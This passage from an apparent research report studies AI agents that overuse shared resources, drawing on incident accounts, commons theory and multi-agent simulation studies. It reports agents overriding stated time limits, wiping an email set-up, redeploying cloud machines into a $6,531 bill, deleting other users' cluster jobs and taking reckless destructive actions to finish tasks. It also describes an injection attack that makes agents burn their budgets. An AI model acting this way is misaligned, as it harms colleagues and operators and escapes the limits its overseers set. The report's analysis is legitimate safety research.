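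The time limit, by contrast, was stated, and use still didn't fall. The extra time would have gone into the assigned experiment, so the system seems to have overridden the limit for the sake of the task. A milder reading is that, because its job was to edit experiment code, a time limit in or around that code may have looked like another setting to adjust. Either way, the incident counts against the claim that agents economize as soon as somebody states a limit. However, it is more than two years old, and the models involved were far weaker than today's.

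### Two weeks with agents that had their own machines

A more recent study, *Agents of Chaos* by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, gave agents much more opportunity to accumulate resources. The agents ran around the clock for two weeks in February 2026, each on its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage, an e-mail account and access to the chat service Discord. They used the models Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. Twenty researchers tried to make them fail. The failures included agents stuck in loops, uncontrolled resource use and full storage.

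One loop began without any attack, when an owner told an agent to check its e-mail and respond when appropriate. The agent kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had said when to stop. The researchers first asked it to devise its own way to track replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages. That restriction comes close to a test of whether stating the limit is enough. Each repeated reply followed the instruction to respond to e-mail, but the agent lacked the ordinary understanding that one answer is enough.

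The agents could also act on their own initiative. Every 30 minutes the software prompted them to look for anything that needed attention, and they could schedule jobs for later. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that the agents rarely used these features to keep working toward a goal, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions even when told to work autonomously. An agent trying to gain influence would presumably have done more with a permanent machine and the ability to schedule its own work.

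One agent lost access to its own e-mail while trying to delete a single message. A researcher who was not its owner had asked it to keep a secret and later pressed it to delete the e-mail that contained the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting messages, so it reset its whole e-mail set-up. Shapira and colleagues count this among repeated failures to judge intent, authority, ownership and proportionality. The agent behaved badly, but this does not look like power-seeking, because a power-seeking agent should try to keep its e-mail access.

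These observations can't establish how often agents overuse resources, which Shapira and colleagues didn't try to measure. They were looking for single examples of serious failure, using early software that they set up without following its security advice. Restraint over two weeks is also weak evidence about more capable models. Participants deliberately tried to exhaust the agents' resources, so some of the consumption came from those efforts rather than from a missed norm or power-seeking.

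### Overuse that an attacker provokes

MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists one called *Agentic Resource Consumption*, in which an attacker gets an agent to make expensive tool calls that waste resources and use up its budget. The attacker hides instructions in text or data that the agent will read, such as to summarise a passage 1,000 times or translate a paragraph into 50 languages. An attacker can also get an agent to delegate tasks to itself repeatedly until the system stalls.

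These cases differ because the excess comes from the attacker's instructions and would disappear without them. The remedy is to stop untrusted text from steering the agent, but that would not help with the agent on the cluster, whose only instruction came from its user. The two problems overlap a little, since an agent with good judgement about resources might question a request for 1,000 summaries whoever sent it, which would make some attacks less effective.

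Overuse sometimes results from theft rather than from anything an agent did. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a three-person agency whose cloud bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and ran up $14,000 in charges in one day by using Claude models.

### The $6,531 scan

In May 2026 an agent ran up a large bill while trying to index DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise the technology behind the internet. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is the fullest account and reproduces messages from the people involved. The agent introduced itself on 9 May and asked the administrators to register it. Its key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, would expire in a week, and its user wanted the index by then.

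Lan Tian's post explains that many DN42 participants don't mind scans, in which a program contacts every address to see which ones respond. People who run scans usually announce them on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate. The network's policies state these expectations but don't define "reasonable", so an agent could have found the written rule but would still have had to work out a specific rate.

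*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) gives the technical details but wrongly identifies Lan Tian as the operator. The agent planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second from five large cloud machines with 48 processors each, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. It followed one of the network's customs by joining the chat channels to collect opt-out requests, but it badly misjudged another. Most of the bill arose because, each time the set-up failed, the agent deployed the same machines again without removing the previous ones. The total reached $6,531.30 in about a day, and AWS later reduced it to $1,894.

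The duplicates didn't help the scan. They didn't give the agent a reserve for later either, because they were running up charges on a key that was about to expire. The agent stopped when the operator shut it down. Cross describes it as resisting shutdown, but the people it ignored were strangers trying to distract it. The operator wrote that the cost was too high and promised a smaller agent with a strict limit of 100 megabits per second, a two-hundredth of the original plan. The smaller agent would have been a natural test of whether stating the limit works, though one agent obeying it would have been weak evidence.

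Outsiders may have caused some of the waste. DN42 participants tried to waste the agent's paid outgoing traffic and to trap it in "tarpits", which feed a language model endless nonsense, so the case belongs partly under MITRE's heading. But the repeated deployments, which the agent made without being tricked, are enough to explain a large bill.

### Agents that end other jobs

An incident at Anthropic is harder to explain as a missed norm, because the agent ended jobs other than its own. Mowshowitz describes it in the commentary on the company's August 2026 Risk Report. An employee whose use of AI wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting further agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent deleted many other jobs, which led the company to notice and stop it. The deletion seems to have been accidental, and if so, it is evidence of the agent's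 carelessness but only weak evidence about its goals.

Agents that shut one another down on purpose would be a harder case. Suppose several agents, each working for a different researcher, end up by mistake in the same working directory and share a rate limit, which caps the number of requests a service accepts in a given period. Each request one agent makes leaves fewer for the others. Some of the agents then shut down the others.

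An agent that stopped a colleague's work to finish its own faster would seem to contradict the claim that overusing agents don't defend resources. Removing a competitor for a scarce supply is the behaviour Omohundro predicted. It would also be hard to argue that the agent had missed a subtle norm. The eight researchers might disagree about whether 12 GPUs is too many, but none of them would need to explain that stopping a colleague's work is unacceptable.

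An agent could still stop other users' processes for two reasons that don't involve general power-seeking. It might find unfamiliar processes changing its files, mistake them for leftovers from a crashed job, and clear them up as a matter of routine. In that case, it would have failed to recognise that they belonged to legitimate users. Alternatively, it might know that the processes were doing assigned work and stop them because they were in the way of its own task. This would be a much more serious fault, since the agent would be overriding a limit.

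An experiment could separate these readings by varying the two sources of conflict. One set of agents would share a directory but have separate rate limits, and another would share a rate limit but have separate directories. If shutdowns happened only in the shared directory, the likely cause would be interference with files, whereas if they happened when only the rate limit was shared, it would be competition for the resource. Experimenters should also tell half the agents in each set beforehand that the others are doing authorised work. If those agents still shut others down, confusion could not explain it. If an agent kept others out after finishing its own task, the missed-norm explanation would be much harder to defend.

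The behaviour Anthropic has seen in its own models looks more like single-minded pursuit of a task than a wider ambition. Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that the model sometimes took concerning actions to get round obstacles to a task. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on that model, reports that the company was "fairly confident" that the worst behaviour of early versions came from attempts to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, not from hidden goals. The summary also gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions in production systems: 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. A drop this large suggests that training can reduce recklessness, though a low score doesn't rule out serious trouble in an unplanned situation.

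Whether an agent wanted power or only wanted to finish its task makes little difference to the person whose compute job disappears. Mowshowitz criticises the August report on similar grounds, because its main threat model for misaligned AI concentrates on intentional harm and excludes honest mistakes. Harm that an agent causes incidentally while pursuing another goal can therefore receive too little attention. Knowing why an agent overused resources still helps in choosing a remedy, but it is a poor guide to how much damage to expect.

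### Whether training rewards power-seeking

Training could also turn a failure to consider other users into something that looks much like power-seeking. Suppose reinforcement learning repeatedly places a model on a simulated cluster with no other users and scores only the final result. Taking every GPU raises its score each time, so at first the model does this as a means to a good result. After enough repetition, it may take whatever is available out of habit, even when the task has no use for it.

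According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has a Claude Mythos model examine all its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, using a broad questionnaire. The questions include whether a task rewards maximising real-world influence, pursuing open-ended objectives, or seeking power or resources as a means to something else. The aim is to find environments whose winning strategies would amount to power-seeking if a model used them in the real world.

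Mowshowitz approves of the check but points out that it assumes models will do each task the way its designers intended. If a task is impossible as written, or has a shortcut nobody noticed, the model may learn from a shortcut instead. An environment could look harmless on the questionnaire and still reward a model for stopping another user's job, because the designers never considered that the model might try this.

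## Why shared resources run out and how people have prevented it

Both explanations of the weekend takeover attribute it to something in the agent, either a norm it missed or a wish for power. Research on fisheries, forests and irrigation has found that the situation can also cause overuse. When several parties share a resource and each counts only its own gains, they take too much, even if all understand what is happening and none wants power. An AI agent that works hard for one user is in this position unless something leads it to consider the harm to everyone else.

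### What makes a resource a commons

In *Beyond Markets and States*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) classifies goods by two properties. The first is rivalry, which Ostrom calls subtractability, and it is how much one person's use leaves less for others. The second is how hard it is to keep people from using the good. A commons, or common-pool resource, is high on both. In a lake, every fish that one boat catches is lost to the other boats, and nobody can easily fence off the water.

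A common-pool resource is rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others, and it is hard to keep people from using it. Many computing resources don't meet both conditions. Open-source software isn't rival, because downloading a copy leaves everyone else's intact. A GPU in a commercial cloud is rival, but the company can turn away anyone who doesn't pay. Resources that are open to strangers fit the definition better. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) counts the internet as a common-pool resource. A hobby network such as DN42 is a small example, since anyone who joins can send traffic that other members' machines have to handle. An administrator's attention also fits if everyone has the administrator's address.

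The eight researchers' cluster is a borderline case. Its GPUs are rival, but it isn't a commons with respect to outsiders, because the administrator could close an account in a minute. Among the eight, it works like a commons, because nobody wants to shut out a colleague and, without quotas, the group has no milder way to limit anyone's use. Keeping outsiders away doesn't solve that problem. In their work on groundwater, Gardner, Moore and Walker (1997) observed severe overuse even when access was limited to eight users.

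Compute also recovers much faster than most natural resources. A lake may need years to recover from overfishing, while overuse of compute causes delays but seldom does lasting damage.

### A game of overuse

A simple game shows how overuse arises. Each of *n* users takes an amount *x* of a resource, and together they take *X*. Each unit is worth *A* − *X* to whoever takes it, so units lose value as total use grows and become worthless when *X* reaches *A*. A user who takes *x* therefore earns *x*(*A* − *X*).

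Each self-interested user treats the others' use as fixed. If the others take *Y* in total, a user who takes *x* earns *x*(*A* − *Y* − *x*), which is highest at *x* = (*A* − *Y*)/2. When all *n* users choose this way, *Y* equals (*n* − 1)*x*, so each takes *A*/(*n* + 1) and total use is *nA*/(*n* + 1). If total use is *X*, the group earns *X*(*A* − *X*), which is highest at *X* = *A*/2. The users therefore earn a fraction 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of the most they could earn together, which is 89% for two users, 40% for eight, and 4% for a hundred.

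Suppose *A* is 72 and the eight users start at the group's optimum, taking 4.5 units each and earning 4.5 × 36 = 162. If one user takes another unit, that user earns 5.5 × 35 = 192.5, a gain of 30.5. The other seven lose 4.5 each, or 31.5 in all, so the group is slightly worse off. But all eight have the same reason to take more, and they stop only when each is taking 8 units and earning 64, because nobody can then gain by changing their use alone.

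An agent playing this game only for its user would overuse the resource even with full knowledge of the other seven, because it wouldn't count their losses. Telling such an agent about its user's colleagues won't be enough unless it also gives their interests some weight or follows a norm that accounts for them.

The result depends on the number of separate decision-makers. If each of the eight researchers started ten agents, and each agent pursued only its own part of the work, there would be 80 decision-makers and the group would keep about 5% of the benefit. If each researcher's ten agents instead divided up a total chosen for their user, there would still be only eight decision-makers.

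### Waiting times near full load

The game models a cluster poorly in one respect, because its units lose value steadily from the start, while the first few jobs on an empty cluster delay nobody. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes delays on a cluster better.

In the simplest model, jobs arrive at random at an average rate λ, and one machine runs them in order of arrival. Their lengths vary randomly (following an exponential distribution) around an average *S*. The load ρ = λ*S* is the fraction of time the machine is busy. A new job finds *L* others there on average, waits about *S* for each of them, and then takes *S* itself, so its average time in the system is *T* = *S*(*L* + 1). The average number of jobs in the system also equals the arrival rate times how long each one stays, so *L* = λ*T*. Putting the two together gives *T* = *S* + ρ*T*, and so

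*T* = *S*/(1 − ρ)

At 50% load, a job takes 2 average job lengths to finish, including time spent waiting. At 80% it takes 5, and at 95% it takes 20. An agent that checks a machine at 80% load sees a fifth of the capacity unused. If it takes three quarters of that spare capacity, the load rises to 95% and everyone's jobs will take four times as long to finish.

With 64 GPUs running many jobs at once, waits are shorter at the same load and start to climb later, but they still rise steeply as the cluster fills. An agent with enough trials to fill every gap all weekend keeps the load at 100%, where the formula gives no finite wait. How bad this is for colleagues depends on whether the scheduler's allocation rules let their jobs go first.

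### Hardin's pasture

The biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, made the best-known argument that users will ruin a shared resource. On a pasture open to all, a herdsman who adds an animal receives nearly all the proceeds from selling it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Every herdsman therefore gains by adding another animal, and then another, and Hardin wrote that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". The game above is milder, because its users bear enough of the damage to stop before the resource is worthless.

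Hardin wrote mainly about population growth and argued that people must give up the freedom to decide how many children to have, but parts of the reasoning apply more widely. Hardin held that whether an act is wrong depends on the state of the system at the time, so dumping waste may be harmless on an empty frontier but unbearable in a city. Likewise, in the case of the idle cluster at 3 a.m., the same 64 GPUs may or may not be too many, depending on the circumstances. Hardin also treated pollution as a commons problem in reverse, in which people put something in instead of taking something out, such as advertising signs that spoil everyone's view. Forgotten checkpoints and needless messages are more like pollution than grazing, because the agent saves itself some tidying and other people have to deal with the result.

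Hardin's case against relying on conscience is the most serious challenge to teaching agents restraint. He argued that if a society asks people to hold back voluntarily, those who listen do worse than those who don't, and over generations the appeal selects against conscience. Selection against restraint could happen much faster among AI agents, because a user can switch to a different product within the hour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents sharing a pool of online-service credits that their organisation refills each day. It concludes that the shared system has to enforce the controls, because agents that hold back get less than those that don't.

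Hardin's own remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". For example, a town that wants drivers to share parking spaces installs meters and fines people who overstay, rather than appealing to their sense of duty. But the selection argument assumes that people choose agents by results alone. A researcher has a reason to prefer an agent that leaves some GPUs for colleagues if those colleagues can find out whose agent took the GPUs and complain.

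### Ostrom's reply

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom answered that Hardin had described a resource without rules and then concluded that its users couldn't make any. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises her point as being that real commons are rarely open to everyone. Communities with defined membership have governed irrigation systems, alpine pastures and inshore fisheries for centuries.

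Ostrom assembled extensive evidence that people can manage shared resources themselves. One analysis covered 44 groups of inshore fishers, none of them managed by a government, and 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could take. Researchers in Nepal compiled a database of 229 irrigation systems and found that those run by farmers tended to be in better repair, distribute water more evenly and produce more rice than those run by government agencies. Outside control could make matters worse. Many developing countries nationalised land and water in the 1950s and 1960s, which cancelled the local rules. Ostrom notes that these countries lacked the money and staff to monitor use, so in practice the resources became open to all.

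Ostrom had hoped to find specific rules associated with success. The case studies contained 27 different rules about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could take, but none worked everywhere. This is a reason not to train agents to follow a fixed rule such as "take no more than an equal share". That rule would suit some groups, but in others it would leave half the cluster unused or offend the person who paid for it.

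The long-lasting arrangements shared more general features, which Ostrom described in eight design principles. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) interprets these as ways to align individuals' interests with those of their group. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested the principles against 77 cases and split three of them in two. The table matches each principle to something the eight researchers could do. Its last column counts the cases in which the group succeeded with the principle in place or failed without it. The totals differ because many case studies lacked information on some principles.

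| Principle | Equivalent on a shared cluster | Cases that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | A list of who has an account, whose agent is whose, and which machines they share | Users: 53 of 63. Resource: 29 of 42 |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to contributions | Looser limits on quiet weekends, and a larger share for whoever paid for more GPUs | Conditions: 25 of 30. Proportion: 20 of 22 |
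| 3. Most users can help change the rules | All eight researchers decide what their agents may use | 36 of 49 |
| 4. Monitoring by people who answer to the users | Usage records that all eight can read, with a name beside every job | Monitors present: 50 of 63. Monitors accountable: 35 of 38 |
| 5. Penalties that start small | A message, then a paused queue, then a suspended account | 25 of 36 |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A channel where a colleague can ask for GPUs back and get an answer the same hour | 32 of 42 |
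| 7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to make rules | The university's computing department leaves the group's arrangement alone | 35 of 51 |
| 8. Nested layers of organisation | Each agent has a limit within its user's share, which lies within the group's share of a larger centre | 34 of 51 |

Cox and colleagues also scored 91 studies on how well they supported the principles, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Most of the criticism came from nine mainly theoretical papers, which averaged 2.33. Some principles had stronger support than others. Only 1 of 9 failed groups had monitors who answered to the users, but 13 of 20 failed groups had nested layers of organisation, so nesting does little to distinguish success from failure.

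These are correlations, and some may reflect reverse causation. One study that Cox and colleagues cite found forests in worse condition where villages hired guards, probably because villages hire guards when their forests are already in trouble. The reviewers worked at Indiana University, where Ostrom's research group was based, but to guard against bias they had two people score every study and kept the lower score when the two disagreed. A larger problem for this report is that 86 of the 91 studies concerned forests, fisheries, irrigation or pasture. Cox and colleagues advise treating the principles as factors that make success more likely, and they accept the criticism that the list is incomplete. Trust within the group and pressure from outside markets also matter.

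### Experiments on talking and punishing

Field studies can't show which part of an arrangement makes it succeed, so *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested communication and punishment separately and together in the laboratory. In each experiment, eight people each received 10 or 25 tokens per round. They could invest each token in a private account with a fixed return or in a common account whose return depended on how much everyone invested in it. They decided anonymously and learned only the group's total.

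The set-up is almost exactly the game above. EconPort's *Investment Game* gives the payoffs for a later version with the same predicted outcomes. A token in the private account earned 5 cents, and *X* tokens in the common account earned 23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents altogether. Subtracting the 5 cents that each of those *X* tokens would have earned in the private account leaves a gain of 0.25 × *X*(72 − *X*), so *A* is 72. Theory therefore predicts that people will put a total of 64 tokens in the common account, although 36 would earn the group the most.

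When people could not talk to each other, groups with 10 tokens per person earned 37% of the possible gain, close to the 40% that the theory predicts. Groups with 25 tokens per person could do more damage and earned −3%, slightly worse than if they had left the common account alone. Investment rose and fell in waves because many people put in more when the common account had just paid over 5 cents a token and less when it hadn't. Ostrom reports that Peter Deadman (1997) wrote simple programs that had no desire for power and no norms, only such rules of thumb, and that they produced the same waves and similar losses.

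The researchers then let some groups talk face to face before each round, although their decisions stayed anonymous and nobody enforced their promises. They let players in other groups pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. The table gives Ostrom's figures for groups with 25 tokens each.

| Treatment | Share of possible gain | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | −3% | |
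| Talking before every round | 62% | |
| Fines only | 39% | Gains wiped out |
| One conversation, then fines | 85% | 69% |
| Group designs its own agreement and fines | 93% | About 90% |

Talking worked even better when each person had 10 tokens. Those groups earned nearly the maximum, and people broke their agreements on only 19 of 368 occasions. Offenders often started complying again after a scolding such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", even though nobody knew who had broken the agreement. Fines alone raised investment returns but cost as much as they added, partly because some people who had been fined took revenge on those they suspected of fining them.

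The 93% figure comes from only four groups. Two others had the same chance to make an agreement but declined, and they earned 56%. Groups that agree on rules may contain more cooperative people, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

Talking also helped in later experiments. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes one that Ostrom was involved in, with a more realistic set-up in which participants moved figures around a screen to collect tokens. The magazine Reason describes a similar result, in which the average harvest fell from 265 tokens to 247 when people could punish one another but not talk. The researchers suggested that people can't tell from a penalty alone whether the problem was how much they took, how fast, or where. Similarly, an agent whose jobs disappear from the queue may assume there was a crash and resubmit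 them unless the administrator gives a reason.

Letting people discuss a limit can work better than imposing one. In a field experiment in Colombia that Ostrom describes, villagers in five communities discussed how much time to spend harvesting from a forest. In five others, the experimenters imposed the best limit and told people they had a 1 in 16 chance of an inspection. The villagers with the imposed limit took more than those who had talked it over.

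### Which principles carry over to AI agents

Ostrom concluded that groups do about as badly as the theory predicts only when people can't communicate and know nothing of one another's reputations. Agents on a cluster start out in roughly the same position. Two agents working for different researchers may see each other only as entries in a queue. If they act only to improve their own users' results, the game should roughly predict what they do. But language models have learned from a great deal of human writing about fairness and sharing, so they may not behave like the game's players. Researchers have begun to test this in simulations.

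The group's members have to be people, because agents are too easy to copy. If each agent counted as a user with an equal share, a researcher could claim most of the cluster by starting a thousand of them. The principle of clear boundaries therefore has to apply to the eight researchers, and each agent has to draw on its user's share. For the same reason, only people should vote on the rules, though agents may supply useful information about what they need.

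Monitoring should work better on a cluster than in a forest too large for guards to watch completely, because a scheduler can record every job and the user behind it. Somebody still has to look at the records, though. Cox and colleagues describe a Peruvian irrigation system where farmers water one section at a time, so everyone can see who is taking water without special effort. A usage chart on the page where researchers submit their jobs would similarly show them who is using the cluster.

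Penalties are harder to transfer to AI agents. In the laboratory, a scolding worked because the offender remembered it and minded. An agent may begin its next task with no memory of the last one, and the researcher may have a dozen copies running that never received the message. The administrator can pause an agent's queue to stop the immediate harm, but preventing a repeat requires a more lasting step, such as changing the instructions the agent reads at the start of each task, or telling its user or the developer that trains the model. One advantage of the missing memory is that a line in a shared instruction file can reach every new copy at once, while a human group has to persuade its members one by one. The copies might still disobey that line, as the AI Scientist's attempts to extend its own time limit show.

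A stake in the future is the hardest thing to reproduce in an AI agent. Ostrom found that lasting commons tended to admit people who lived nearby and would need the resource for years to come. Cox and colleagues report a related argument by Singleton and Taylor (1992) that successful groups are communities of "mutually vulnerable actors". An agent with a deadline on Monday loses nothing if the cluster is unusable on Tuesday, and no colleague can refuse it a favour next month. But its user will still be sharing the cluster with the other seven, so she has good reason to care what they think of her agent.

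## What groups of AI agents do with a shared resource

Since 2024, researchers have been giving groups of AI agents a simulated shared resource and recording what happens to it, to test how well the overuse game predicts what the agents do.

A group can overuse a resource because its members misjudge how much use it can sustain, because they know the limit and exceed it anyway, or because they are willing to hold back but can't agree on who takes what. The missed-norm explanation covers only misjudgement, so it matters which cause the experiments show.

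### Fishing from a simulated lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known simulation, to test whether language models can manage a commons. In its fishery, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons each. The lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons, and a run succeeds if it lasts 12 months. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

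Most of the 15 models never made the lake last the full year, and small ones usually emptied it in the first month. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53.3% of its runs.

Much of this overfishing looks like misjudgement. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch outside the group, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept fish in their lakes for longer. A reminder based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" lengthened survival by four months on average. It warned agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a specific amount, which the researchers supplied. The reminder therefore gave agents the limit as well as a reason to respect it.

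Communication also helped. Among the four most successful models, agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource by 22% compared with those that could. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a catch at or below the sustainable amount. They may have needed a way to coordinate, but a conversation also lets an agent that has calculated the sustainable amount correctly fix the others' mistakes.

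### How newer models do

Models from 2025 and 2026 often sustain a plentiful resource. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four agents a shared pool of $120. After each round, the money left in the pool doubled, up to the original $120. GPT-5, o3 and three other models sustained the pool for 12 rounds in every run, and o4-mini did so in 40% of runs.

One of those three was GPT-4o, which scored 53.3% in GovSim, so improvement in models doesn't fully explain the higher scores. Agents also have less incentive to take from the shared resource in Borah's game. An agent that takes $3 gains one point but immediately loses three quarters of a point, because the four agents share the value of whatever is left. In GovSim, an agent earns nothing from a fish it leaves in the lake until it catches one later.

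Borah then let one agent move last, after seeing what the other three had taken. When this agent had the same $30 cap as the others, GPT-5 groups still sustained the pool in every run. When it could take everything left, no GPT-5 group reached round 12, and the groups lasted 3.8 rounds on average. The model seems to have treated access to the whole pool as permission to use much of it. Poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-5 had sustained the pool under the same regrowth rule when the caps were equal. An agent on a cluster without quotas is in a similar position, since it can see which GPUs are free and take them all.

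Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, kept GovSim's lake and its conversations but made fishing necessary. Each of the five agents needs 7 units a round, and an agent that can't make up a shortfall from savings drops out for good. Together they need 35 units a round. The lake can yield 50 in the plentiful version, but in the scarce version it shrinks until it can yield only 28. Some groups could also write rules, such as catch limits, as short programs and vote on them. The table shows the share of runs that reached round 12 with at least one agent still fishing, based on five runs per model and setting.

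| Model | Plentiful | Plentiful, with own rules | Scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| All models | 72.5% | 85% | 20% |

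None of these models was among the strongest of late 2026, and five runs per model is very few. Reaching round 12 also isn't always a good result, because an agent can fail its user by holding back too much. Mistral Large 3 never overfished the plentiful lake, but on average only 1.6 of its five agents were left at the end, because the others had caught too little to live on.

The kind of overuse has changed since 2024. GovSim counted an action as overuse when one agent took more than the whole group's sustainable catch. For one model in 2024, 47% of actions met this definition, but in Rehm's runs the share never exceeded about 1%. The group as a whole still took too much in 21% of rounds in those runs when fish were plentiful, and in more than half when they were scarce. Most catches looked moderate individually but added up to too much, as several hundred ordinary job submissions can on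 a cluster.

In the scarce version, 28 units feed only four agents. The agents knew how the lake worked and could talk, so ignorance and lack of communication don't explain the failures well. They often drafted rules that would have reduced demand by removing members, but when the ballot named who would go, only 2 of 118 such rules passed.

### Draining a shared energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) removed the conversations and looked for the point at which overuse begins. Four copies of a model each manage the electricity of one household, which produces 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 at night. To cover the 2.75 kWh shortfall, each copy can request electricity from a shared reserve or switch off some of the household's demand. It can also put the household's daytime surplus into the reserve.

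The agents couldn't see one another's requests. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply going. They also told it that the reserve was finite, that what one agent used was lost to the others, and that heavy use could reduce later capacity for everyone. They didn't ask the agents to cooperate or tell them how much use was sustainable.

The reserve holds 60 kWh and starts half full. When it contains *S* kWh, it gains *rS*(1 − *S*/60) in a round, which is highest at *S* = 30. The researchers changed only the rate *r*, so the most the reserve could regain in a round was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh, while the four households' total shortfall stayed at 11 kWh.

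GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 were each run ten times in every setting, for 24 rounds a run. When the reserve could replace 11 kWh a round, all three models kept it at or near its most productive level. When it could replace less, all three ran it down, and in the scarcest setting 29 of 30 runs nearly emptied it.

Saving the reserve would have taken little restraint. In the scarcest setting, the agents needed to cut their combined use by one sixth, from 11 to 9.17 kWh, or less than half a kWh per agent.

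Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the overuse self-defeating because the agents that drained the reserve were the ones that needed it later. In the scarcest setting, the agents had to fall back on electricity from the public grid, and at least 93% of that use came in the second half of the run. The researchers also call the overuse a coordination failure, meaning that separate choices led to a harmful outcome the group could have avoided.

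To show that draining the reserve was avoidable, they calculated what an ideal planner choosing for all four households would do, and what four ideal self-interested households would do. Both kept the reserve healthy if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, the self-interested households drained it about as far as the models had. Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The models behaved as though they gave too little weight to their own later needs.

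"Coordination failure" describes an outcome without identifying its cause. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that poor planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve refills, or an inability to coordinate could each produce the same pattern. One of their checks helps a little to separate these causes. With more reasoning effort in the scarcest setting, Gemini's average shortfall below the most productive level fell from 45.5% to 10.2%. The extra reasoning gave the Gemini agents no new way to communicate, so misjudgement probably explains much of their overuse at the lower effort level. GPT and Grok showed no significant change.

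### Competing for an unknown capacity

GPUs don't need time to regrow, so a cluster is more like experiments in which agents compete for a fixed number of places. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), there are seven agents and between one and six places, and each agent decides every round whether to try for a place or hold back. If more agents try than there are places, the system is overloaded, and those that tried lose a point while those that held back gain one. If there are enough places, the scores are reversed. The agents know how many tried in recent rounds, but not the number of places or the size of the group.

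The agents use very small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model predicts the next number in the record of past attempts. A separate program, which is given the capacity when the model is not, adds up the model's probabilities for all the numbers that would fit. This sum is the probability that the agent tries to use the resource. In some versions, the agents also learn from their scores whether to follow the prediction or go against it.

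Johnson compared these agents with a simple baseline of identical agents that each flip a weighted coin. When there were places for fewer than about half the agents, a mixture of different models that learned from experience overloaded the system more often than the baseline did. With more places, the same mixture reduced overload almost to zero. The change came at about half for groups of 7, 11 and 15 agents. Identical agents that learned did worst when places were scarce, because they could all move together.

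Johnson attributes this to agents sorting themselves into opposing blocs whose members try for places together. A bloc of three overloads a system with two places but not one with four. Letting agents join others with similar tendencies limited the size of the blocs, which reduced overload when places were scarce but slightly increased it when they were plentiful.

The coin-flippers had an important advantage, though, because Johnson built in the right share by setting their chance of trying to the number of places divided by the number of agents. With one place and seven agents, this rule overloads the system in 26% of rounds, while the most elaborate agents did so in 91.5%. Part of that gap arises simply because the agents had to work out their share themselves.

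The study provides little evidence about whether models misjudge limits, because the models only continued a sequence of numbers and a separate program did the reasoning about capacity. It does show how a group can go wrong when its members react to the same record.

Larger models don't seem to avoid the problem. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) found that agents in a similar game often did worse than coin flips would have, and that failures were more frequent with more capable agents. According to Johnson, the models were GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

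### Why similar agents fail together

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a more extreme case. The company asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests for each accepted job.

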